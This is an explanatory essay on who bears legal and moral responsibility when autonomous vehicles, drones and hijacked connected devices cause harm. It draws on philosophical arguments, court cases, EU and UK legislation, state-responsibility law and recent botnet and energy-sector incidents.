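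Königs accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that they matter. If an engineer releases an autonomous vehicle without trying to identify its risks, and it injures bystanders, the engineer is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle was. A gap can therefore arise only when everyone took due care and nobody meant any harm. On this account, anyone who responds to a gap by becoming careless, as is usually feared, is open to blame again. Königs also thinks that an army can show respect for the dead without blaming anyone, for example with monuments, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might require autonomous weapons.

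Champagne considers this position incoherent because a responsibility gap is bad by definition, so nobody can admit that one exists and remain unconcerned. This is mostly a point about words, because Königs defines a gap simply as the absence of anyone to blame that results from a machine's autonomy. Champagne's better argument is that engineers cannot take due care with a machine that truly decides for itself, because they cannot foresee and limit its acts. But Champagne also says that only autonomy resembling free will creates the gap, and that nobody has yet built a robot with such autonomy. If so, the objection does not apply to the cars and drones now in use.

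A more practical problem for Königs is that nobody has settled what due care means for a new kind of machine. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers. It is unclear whether a company that launches a service after 20 million miles has taken due care. Until a court or regulator sets a standard, people will disagree about whether a particular death leaves a responsibility gap.

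Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. The argument starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener holds that the driver still owes the parents an answer, because the driver caused a type of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. Saying it was just bad luck and walking away would insult them.

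Many people are in the lorry driver's position when an autonomous vehicle crashes. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes the vehicle speed up on a clear road but occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither decision alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both owe the victim an explanation, and neither can refuse on the grounds that the other also owes one.

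Kiener is right that the number of contributors is no reason to excuse them all. But people can owe an explanation without deserving blame, so a victim could be owed explanations by twenty people, none of whom deserves punishment. Kiener has shown that someone owes an explanation, but Matthias's and Sparrow's question about blame remains open.

Such a situation can also arise without a clever machine. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. Several people made mistakes, but the manslaughter case against the company collapsed because prosecutors could not prove the offence against any senior individual. Parliament eventually passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which allows a jury to convict a company for gross failures in how its senior managers organised its activities.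 Legislation can therefore close some gaps in criminal law.

When many people share responsibility, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a human operator absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the technology and its makers. Elish cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots faced confusing instrument readings. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

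### Four kinds of responsibility

The philosophers are arguing mainly about moral blame. An injured person may care more about one of the other kinds.

| Kind of responsibility | What has to be true | Who can bear it | Does it need someone to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Somebody deserves censure, for example for carelessness or malice | People, and perhaps organisations | Yes |
| Criminal guilt | A prosecutor has proved an offence, usually including intent, recklessness or negligence | People and, in many countries, companies | Usually |
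| Civil compensation | The law requires payment, because of carelessness, a defective product or an insurance rule | People, companies, insurers and public funds | No |
| State responsibility | An act belongs to a state and breaches one of its international obligations | States | No |

New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for injuries regardless of fault, so a person hit by a driverless car could be compensated without suing anyone. In Britain, a 2018 law requires the insurer to pay the victim of a crash caused by an insured vehicle that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

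Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, thinks civil law can deal with most harm by autonomous vehicles. As software takes over the driving, claims will shift from drivers to manufacturers, who will pass the cost on in the price of the car. A hacker who causes a crash raises much the same legal questions as a stranger who cuts a car's brake cables. Chesterman is more worried about criminal law, because most traffic offences are written for a human driver. With weapons, the hardest question is whether it is moral for anyone to delegate a decision to kill, which better compensation rules would not answer.

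In war, criminal law may also fail to hold anyone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders can be guilty of crimes by forces under their control if they should have known about the crimes and did not try to prevent them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the commander to have overlooked. Most war crimes also require intent, so a commander who was careless with an unpredictable weapon may not be guilty of one. The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious harm of this kind as a "war tort", whether or not any soldier is guilty.

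### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her at about 40 miles per hour. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. The car had detected her, but its software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. According to Chesterman's account of the investigators' preliminary report, the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. Uber had disabled that function to avoid erratic driving, and had not designed the system to alert the person behind the wheel.

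That person was Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Police concluded that Vasquez had probably been watching a television programme on a phone. The different kinds of responsibility then fell in different places:

- Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. Chesterman takes this as an implicit recognition of liability, though companies also settle to avoid a trial.
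- In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime.
- Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the sentence was three years of supervised probation.

The National Transportation Safety Board's final report named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of operators. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. As Chesterman notes, people who are not actively driving are unlikely to stay alert for long.

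This is close to what Elish describes, since the only person criminally convicted was the one nearest the controls. But if the police were right about the phone, Vasquez was not blameless. The case also does not show a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because people had decided to disable the braking, leave out an alert and rely on one operator. All of them could have foreseen that a distracted operator might miss a pedestrian.

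### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old who was standing beside the SUV, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

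Tesla has defended such cases by blaming the driver, and this worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides, who was killed, and Angulo, who was injured, were outside the car and had not chosen to rely on Autopilot. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee mainly responsible and Tesla 33% responsible.

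The jury valued the total harm at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, as reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

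Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, sets out arguments supporting Tesla in its *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). The plaintiffs had said that the car was defective because it lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

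The size of the punitive award is also in dispute. It is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but about 1.6 times the full $129 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

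The verdict is good evidence that a driver's carelessness does not automatically protect a manufacturer from liability, but it came from one jury and does not bind other courts. It also does not establish who would pay if there were no driver. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, so McGee was legally driving the whole time, and much of the argument was about whether Tesla had done enough to keep a human attentive. With a driverless taxi, the victim would have an obvious company to sue but might have more trouble proving a defect, because the software might have misjudged a situation that careful drivers also misjudge.

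Even in this case, evidence was hard to obtain. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla on this subject, reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

### A traffic ticket without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not write a ticket because state law provided for citing a human driver, and the car had none. Parking fines, however, go to a vehicle's registered owner, and Waymo's cars received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024.

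American states had tried several answers by 2019, when Chesterman compared them. Texas treated the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, while Georgia chose the person who causes the vehicle to move. Tennessee went furthest by defining the driving system itself as the driver, though this does not seem to have led to any penalties. It probably could not, because software has no money or licence of its own to lose.

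California closed its gap on 1 July 2026, when a 2024 law began allowing police to issue the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", rather than an ordinary fine, if a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The manufacturer has to report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the company's permits and can restrict or suspend them.

A company may ignore an occasional notice if it doubts that the department will act, so the notices need to carry some threat of enforcement. They could still do more good than ordinary tickets, because a manufacturer that corrects its software can stop the same illegal turn throughout its fleet, while a ticket may improve one driver's behaviour. Chesterman expected traffic law to move this way, with officials treating violations less as moral failings and more as errors to fix.

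Britain has chosen a similar division of responsibility. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes an authorised company answerable to the regulator instead. Most of the act is due to take effect in 2027.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further than most places in separating compensation from blame. Since 1985, manufacturers there have had to pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not careless. The original directive was written with physical goods in mind, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software by itself. A manufacturer could also escape liability by showing that the defect had probably not existed when the product went on the market, which made the directive hard to apply to faults introduced by later updates.

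The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, whether it is built into a machine or runs on a remote server. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after the sale if those defects come from updates under the manufacturer's control or from a failure to provide updates needed for safety. Judges must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

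The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Claimants must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. But once they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may rebut these presumptions.

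The woman who broke her wrist when the fleet braked all at once would benefit if country B were in the EU. She would not have to identify the engineer who wrote the faulty update or prove that anyone was careless. A court can presume a defect when the malfunction is obvious, as it is when an entire fleet stops for a harmless reflection. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, she could claim against the importer. If several companies were liable for the same damage, she could recover the full amount from any one of them. This rule is the legal counterpart of Kiener's view that sharing responsibility does not reduce it.

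She would be less likely to succeed if the vehicles were older, because the new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Cars already on the road stay under the 1985 directive. Her employer could not use the new directive to claim for the working days she missed, because only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data.

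One of the manufacturer's defences depends on foresight, the central idea in Matthias's argument. A company can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is strict because it depends on all the knowledge available, not on what the company knew. Member states can also exclude the defence for some products. But if a driving system failed in a way no expert could have discovered, the victim might receive no compensation under the directive and have to rely on insurance or national law.

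A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who claim that somebody was at fault, such as a hospital that used a robot carelessly. Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that the defendant's fault had led to what an AI system did. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Such claims still depend on national rules, which differ considerably. The EU has therefore made it easier to claim against the makers of machines than against those who use them badly.

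### When a machine's act is a state's act

If a government's machine causes harm abroad, the victim's government may also have a claim. The main guide to such claims is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. International courts treat many of the articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty.

Suppose the coastguard of country A flies a drone that chooses its own route while it looks for smugglers. One night it follows a boat across the border, crashes into a farmhouse in country B and injures the farmer. Nobody in A intended it to leave A's airspace.

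Under Article 2, A is responsible if the conduct is attributable to A and breaches one of A's international obligations. The conduct is attributable to A because Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the conduct of the state, and a coastguard is a state organ. The drone is equipment, like a patrol boat, rather than an organ or a person. The relevant conduct is the coastguard's decision to launch it and let it choose its route.

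The breach is also fairly clear, because the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, forbids aircraft in military, customs or police service to fly over another country without permission. The Articles have no general requirement of intent or carelessness, although particular obligations may have one. A can therefore be responsible even if every engineer and officer involved took due care. Königs thinks that nobody is to blame in that situation.

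Different facts would bring in other Articles.

| Change to the example | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An officer switches off the drone's border limit against orders | 7 | The flight is still A's act |
| A private company flies the drone, using patrol powers that A's law gives it | 5 | The flight is A's act |
| The company has no such powers but follows the coastguard's instructions | 8 | The flight is A's act |
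| Smugglers fly the drone, and A's government later adopts the flight as its own | 11 | The flight becomes A's act |
| Country C knowingly helps A to send the drone over the border unlawfully | 16 | C answers for its help, and A for the flight |

The hardest cases fall under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, when the state gave no clear instructions and the claimant must prove that it had effective control over the particular operation, as the International Court of Justice requires. Autonomy could make this harder to prove. A government might give a company a drone and a broad goal, then say truthfully that neither of them chose the route.

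A might also plead force majeure under Article 23, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance impossible. A sudden storm might qualify, but a software error probably would not, because a state cannot use this excuse if it helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that flies an unpredictable machine near a border has arguably accepted that risk. The reasoning resembles the handbook chapter's example of the driver with epilepsy.

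If A is responsible, it must stop any continuing flights and make full reparation, normally including compensation. The claim under the Articles belongs to country B rather than to the farmer. If the farmer sues A in B's courts, A may claim immunity, though many countries make an exception for injuries on their own territory.

States have already accepted a simpler rule for satellites and other space objects. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, the state that launches a space object must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million. Under a similar rule for drones, the victim's government would avoid much of the argument about breach but would still have to show whose drone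 caused the damage.

Finding out who launched a drone can be difficult even when it is a large aircraft. In March 2022 a Soviet-made drone weighing several tonnes flew over Romania and Hungary and crashed in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. Russia and Ukraine both denied launching it.

International law can sometimes hold a state responsible for harm even when nobody knows who caused it. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never determined who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. The same reasoning could apply to a state that knew of dangerous drones on its territory and gave no warning, but not to one that didn't know they were there. In 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain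 £843,947. Albania refused, and the two countries did not agree on a settlement until 1992.

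## Can a state control devices that are made and run from abroad?

Britain at least knew whose waters its ships had been sailing through. A government whose banks are attacked through household devices may trace the traffic to a hundred countries and find only cameras and routers, whose owners did nothing wrong. Such a network of hijacked devices is called a botnet, and its operator commands it over the internet.

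### One camera, five countries

Suppose a factory in Vietnam makes a cheap security camera, and an online shop in Singapore sells it to a baker in Chile. A man in Canada adds the camera to a botnet, which he uses to flood a German bank's website with traffic. The governments of all five countries can lawfully take some action.

| Country | What its authorities can do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
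| Vietnam (factory) | Set security rules for cameras, including exports | Nearly all the victims are foreign |
| Singapore (shop) | Order the shop to stop selling the model | Other shops elsewhere can sell it |
| Chile (camera) | Ban the model, or have the internet provider disconnect the camera | The camera still works, so the baker has no reason to complain |
| Canada (operator) | Search, arrest and prosecute the man, or extradite him | They must first find out who he is |
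| Germany (bank) | Investigate, help to filter the traffic, charge the man | They cannot search or arrest anyone in the other four countries without permission |

The factory is the cheapest place to prevent the attack, since giving each camera its own password costs very little, but Vietnam would get almost none of the benefit. Chile has the most direct control over the camera, but the camera is one of hundreds of thousands of devices, and disconnecting it would leave the baker without a view of the shop.

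Germany has the strongest motive to act but the least power to do so. It can ask Canada for help, and both countries belong to the Budapest Convention of 2001, whose members agree to outlaw such attacks and preserve electronic evidence for each other. Russia has not joined, and its constitution forbids extraditing citizens. If the man were a Russian living in Russia, Germany could do little more than charge him, freeze any money he kept in Europe and wait for him to leave the country.

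The server that passes on the commands may be in another country, whose police can sometimes help victims in many countries at once. In 2019 French police took over a server in France that controlled a worm called Retadup, and used it to make the worm delete itself from about 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. French law probably did not give them authority over software on computers in Peru. No government is known to have objected, presumably because the worm's removal was welcome.

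### From Mirai to Kimwolf

The Mirai botnet got into cameras and other devices by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. On 21 October 2016, an attack through Mirai devices on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for hours. Researchers later put Mirai's peak at about 600,000 devices, half of Zwitter's figure. Such counts are uncertain because devices change addresses and leave and rejoin a botnet.

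The FBI traced Mirai to three young Americans, who pleaded guilty in 2017 and received probation. The arrests could not end the problem, because one of the three had published Mirai's code three weeks before the attack on Dyn and others were already building botnets from it.

One descendant of Mirai, Aisuru, appeared in late 2024. In October 2025 its operators used it to start another botnet, Kimwolf, which could infect devices on home networks that were supposed to be unreachable from outside, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. According to the US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*, these two botnets and two others, JackSkid and Mossad, had hijacked more than three million devices by March 2026. Most were video recorders, cameras and home routers. Some attacks measured about 30 terabits per second, roughly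 thirty times the size of Mirai's largest in 2016. The operators also rented the devices to other criminals.

On 19 March 2026 American investigators seized domains and servers that the four botnets used, while Canadian and German police acted against the botnets' operators. The US Department of Justice thanked 20 companies and other private organisations for their help. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and operating Kimwolf, and he faces charges in Canada and the United States, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

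This is about as well as police cooperation can go, since the countries were friendly and a suspect lived in one of them. But it did not repair the devices, and another operator can take over a camera that still has the same flaw. Only hundreds of thousands of the three million devices were in the United States, so even if all of those had been secure, the botnets would still have had more than two thirds of the total.

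BadBox 2.0 was probably larger still. Google alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that it contained more than 10 million uncertified Android devices. Many were television boxes, and some were infected before buyers opened the packaging. Google sued 25 unnamed defendants it believed were in China, where an American court cannot enforce an order to stop.

Governments use hijacked devices too. In *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced the seizure of domains for two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had operated the platforms and used them against critical infrastructure. According to Ahmed's *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers* (2026), the hackers hid their attacks behind a botnet of compromised devices. To the victim, such an attack can appear to come from an ordinary home in its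 own country.

Seizing domains also works only against botnets that need them. Sality, a botnet based in Russia, survived for 23 years because its infected machines passed instructions to one another, so police had no central server to seize. Authorities and security experts dismantled it in 2026 (Kapko, 2026, *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*).

### Europe's rules at the point of sale

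The European Union has tried to keep insecure devices off its market. Its Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software that connects to another device or a network.

The act's definitions, published on EUR-Lex, treat as the manufacturer whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name, wherever they are based. The firm in the EU that first supplies a foreign brand's product to the EU market counts as the importer and must check that the manufacturer has complied, so there is usually a firm within the authorities' jurisdiction. Retailers also have duties, and organisations that maintain open-source software for commercial use have lighter ones.

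The act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to NASK's *EU Regulation 2024/2847* (2024). From then on, companies may put a product on the market only if it has no known exploitable flaws, comes with secure settings and keeps out unauthorised users. The manufacturer must list the main software components, fix flaws without delay and normally provide the fixes free. Makers of home security cameras and smart locks must either follow an approved common standard or have an outside body assess the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

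Manufacturers must fix flaws throughout a product's support period. This period should match how long people are likely to use the product and last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Manufacturers may misjudge how long people will use a product. If a manufacturer supports a camera for five years but owners keep it for eight, three of every eight cameras in use will be out of support once sales are steady.

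The act's reporting rules already apply. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident. According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer submits each report once, online, and the emergency response team that receives it passes it to its counterparts in the other member states where the product is on sale.

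More than 50 security experts objected to this duty in 2023, while the act was still a draft. They feared that governments would accumulate details of unrepaired flaws, which spies could exploit or criminals could steal. The final text lets a response team delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances. This limits how many people see the report, but at least one government team still does, so the objection still applies. Without such reports, though, a response team in Chile or Germany can't warn anyone about a flaw that only the manufacturer knows about.

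The act's security requirements do not apply to products already on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, although its reporting duty does cover older products. If cameras last eight years, some insecure ones sold in late 2027 will still be running in 2035. A manufacturer that has gone out of business will not fix its products. The act also cannot secure devices never sold in the EU, and the security firm Synthient found many of Kimwolf's devices in Brazil, Vietnam, India and Saudi Arabia.

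Britain's law is narrower but came earlier. Since April 2024, sellers of connected consumer products there have had to avoid universal default passwords, give people a way to report flaws, and state how long security updates will last. The law sets no minimum update period, so a company can comply by promising very little. But the ban on shared passwords deals with the weakness that made Mirai possible.

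Both laws mainly treat the manufacturer as the device's defender. Under the EU's definition, a vulnerability is actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An ordinary update channel is not a vulnerability in that sense, even if the government of the manufacturer's country could order the company to misuse it.

### The buses in the mountain

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to block outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air. The Yutong bus could, and Yutong could reach the control system for the bus's battery and power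 supply through a Romanian SIM card. The cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet.

Ruter's test demonstrated only access to a system the bus depends on. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or put it out of service. Some of the coverage dropped that qualification, and Fortune (2025) wrote that the test had shown the manufacturer could turn the buses off. Ruter found no evidence of misuse, according to ScandAsia.

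Yutong denied that anyone could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through software, as electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reported. This does not fully answer Ruter, because a bus that loses power stops even if nobody touches its brakes. Yutong contradicted Ruter more directly by saying that it updates a bus only with the operator's approval and that updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not vehicle control, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. An independent test could settle what the current software allows, but a later update might change the answer.

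Ruter's remedy worked regardless of who was right, because the bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world. Engineers could isolate the bus and delay incoming updates to inspect them. Singapore has chosen to have bus software updated on site through a cable (RSIS, 2026). This rules out remote updates, but a technician can still install a bad update, and urgent repairs take longer.

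Arild Tjomsland, who worked on the Oslo tests, thinks removing the connection is not enough. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argued in *ITS Norway mener* that adding or removing one SIM card does not solve the security problem.

Denmark also reviewed its buses and found no documented security gap specific to Chinese ones, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. That is plausible, since many European and American vehicles also receive remote updates. The reasons for treating Yutong differently are political and legal. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, and Norway has no security alliance with China. But other governments can also give such orders, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026.

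The Cyber Resilience Act would not have helped Ruter much, because it excludes vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules for vehicle safety. UN regulations cover cybersecurity and software updates for those vehicles, and require manufacturers to protect them against attackers. Like the act, these regulations rely on the manufacturer's good faith.

### Undocumented radios and a real shutdown

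A solar inverter converts the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses. Most modern inverters are online so that owners can see their output and manufacturers can update their software. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who took equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and others, including cellular radios, in some Chinese batteries.

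The report relied on two unnamed people and did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined. An undocumented radio could be a deliberate back door or a standard part that the manufacturer bought for several models and failed to list. Nobody has published evidence that anyone used these radios to disrupt a grid.

The evidence is better for the ordinary, documented connection. In November 2024, inverters from the Chinese manufacturer Deye stopped working in the US and other countries after a remote command, and some displayed a message that their use was not permitted there. The incident was tied to a commercial dispute over who could sell them in the US. It did not threaten the grid, but it showed that someone abroad could switch off equipment in people's homes. No one has shown that the Oslo buses can be switched off in this way.

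The danger to a grid depends on how many inverters stop together. Operators of the continental European grid plan for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. At 5 kilowatts each, 600,000 home inverters would have to switch off at once to reach that level. A single manufacturer with a large market share may be able to switch off that many.

### Advice from the Philippines

Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that some of the remote staff who assist its driverless taxis are based in the Philippines. When a car meets something it cannot interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send pictures and a question to a remote adviser. Waymo says the adviser offers guidance and the car's software keeps control of the driving. The company later told Senator Ed Markey, who had objected to the arrangement, that about 70 such staff, around half of them in the Philippines,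 were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. At about one person for every 43 cars, there are far too few staff to be driving them.

Waymo has therefore acknowledged that people abroad can influence its cars, though there is no public evidence that any of them has done so maliciously. An adviser anywhere can still make a mistake or give away a password. American police could not easily question an adviser in Manila, but the regulator does not need to, because Waymo is an American company that could lose its permits. A state could require Waymo to check its advisers, record all their advice or employ them locally.

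This is a much easier position than Ruter's. Ruter can refuse to buy another Yutong bus, but the people with access to the buses work for a company based in China, under the Chinese government.

### What failed in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during a cold spell with snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that provides heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber incident response teams, found that the hackers got in through internet-facing equipment whose accounts needed only a password. At the wind and solar farms, many devices still had their factory passwords.

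The attackers damaged controllers at the farms, so grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely. The turbines and panels kept generating power. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid. At the large heating plant, security software blocked the program meant to destroy data.

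In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) described an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. The attack shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system and briefly interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity. The operators restored them quickly and nobody lost heating, but the Polish government (2026) had been too reassuring in January, when it said there had been no blackout or other negative consequences. The attackers got in through a private mobile network that let any connected device communicate with any other, a setting CERT Polska found to be common in Poland.

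The response team's technical evidence pointed towards Russia's security service, the FSB. The attackers' servers and hijacked routers largely matched those of a group that the FBI links to the FSB's Centre 16. Parts of the destructive software resembled tools used by Sandworm, a different group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska found the resemblance too weak to say whether Sandworm took part. ThePrint reports that other analysts pointed to military intelligence and that Moscow regularly denies responsibility for such attacks.

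On 13 July 2026, more than six months after the attack, Britain and EU states formally attributed it to Centre 16. In EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU blamed Centre 16 for sabotage of Polish heating and power plants. Britain and the EU also announced sanctions on people and organisations connected with Russian cyber operations. Britain's list of 24 names did not include Centre 16 itself.

The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* claimed that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Polish findings and may instead refer to the large heating plant's customers. The attack still did serious damage, and few publicly known attacks have damaged industrial equipment as well as office computers.

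Poland had full authority over every site, so it could have required better passwords before the attack without a treaty or Russia's consent. Punishing the attackers was harder because they were presumably in Russia and apparently worked for its government. The lack of a central authority explains why they are unlikely to face a Polish court, but not why the sites still used factory passwords.

### What an import ban prevents

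A state that distrusts a foreign manufacturer can ban its products. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting connected vehicles. From model year 2027, it bans certain communication and automated-driving software with close links to China or Russia, and from model year 2030 it bans communication hardware with such links. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control cannot sell connected cars in the US from model year 2027, even if they build them there. The rule covers only passenger vehicles. The department left buses and heavy lorries for a separate rule, so this one would not have covered a Yutong bus.

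The best argument for the ban is that it removes a means of control that inspection cannot, because an update can change a device after it has passed any test. The ban does much less against outsiders who break in. The equipment that attackers exploited in Poland included products from Hitachi, the Taiwanese firm Moxa, the American firm Fortinet and the Polish firm Mikronika. A ban on Russian or Chinese products would not have kept out any of this equipment.

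Bans also tend to exempt devices already in use. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new foreign-made drones, but owners could keep flying the ones they had. Removing old equipment is slow and expensive, and a manufacturer that has lost a market has less reason to keep repairing what it sold there.

The EU has decided to withhold funding from solar and storage projects that use Chinese inverters, and the industry body SolarPower Europe complained of "deep uncertainty" about the rules, as reported by Norman (2026), in *SolarPower Europe*. A full ban on inverters from countries that the European Commission considers high-risk could affect about 14% of forecast European solar demand up to 2030, according to *Ban on high-risk PV inverters to impact 14% of EU solar demand* (2026). Not all of that demand would be lost, because some buyers would switch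 to other suppliers and pay more.

In September 2026 the Commission refused to delay the phase-out, Euronews reported in *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). A draft that month suggested the Commission might restrict individual suppliers instead of whole countries, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). This would spare companies that pose little risk, but it would require evidence about each supplier, and a banned company could try to sell through a new brand. *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026) reports that the expert group advising the Commission wants restrictions on high-risk suppliers' components and software in every part of the solar market, including small plug-in systems.

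Avoiding foreign-made buses for security reasons could worsen air pollution in Norway. In August 2026 the transport ministry proposed letting public buyers depart from the zero-emission requirement for buses where security made it necessary, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). If affordable electric buses come mainly from China, some counties may have to choose between buying electric buses they distrust and buying buses that burn fuel.

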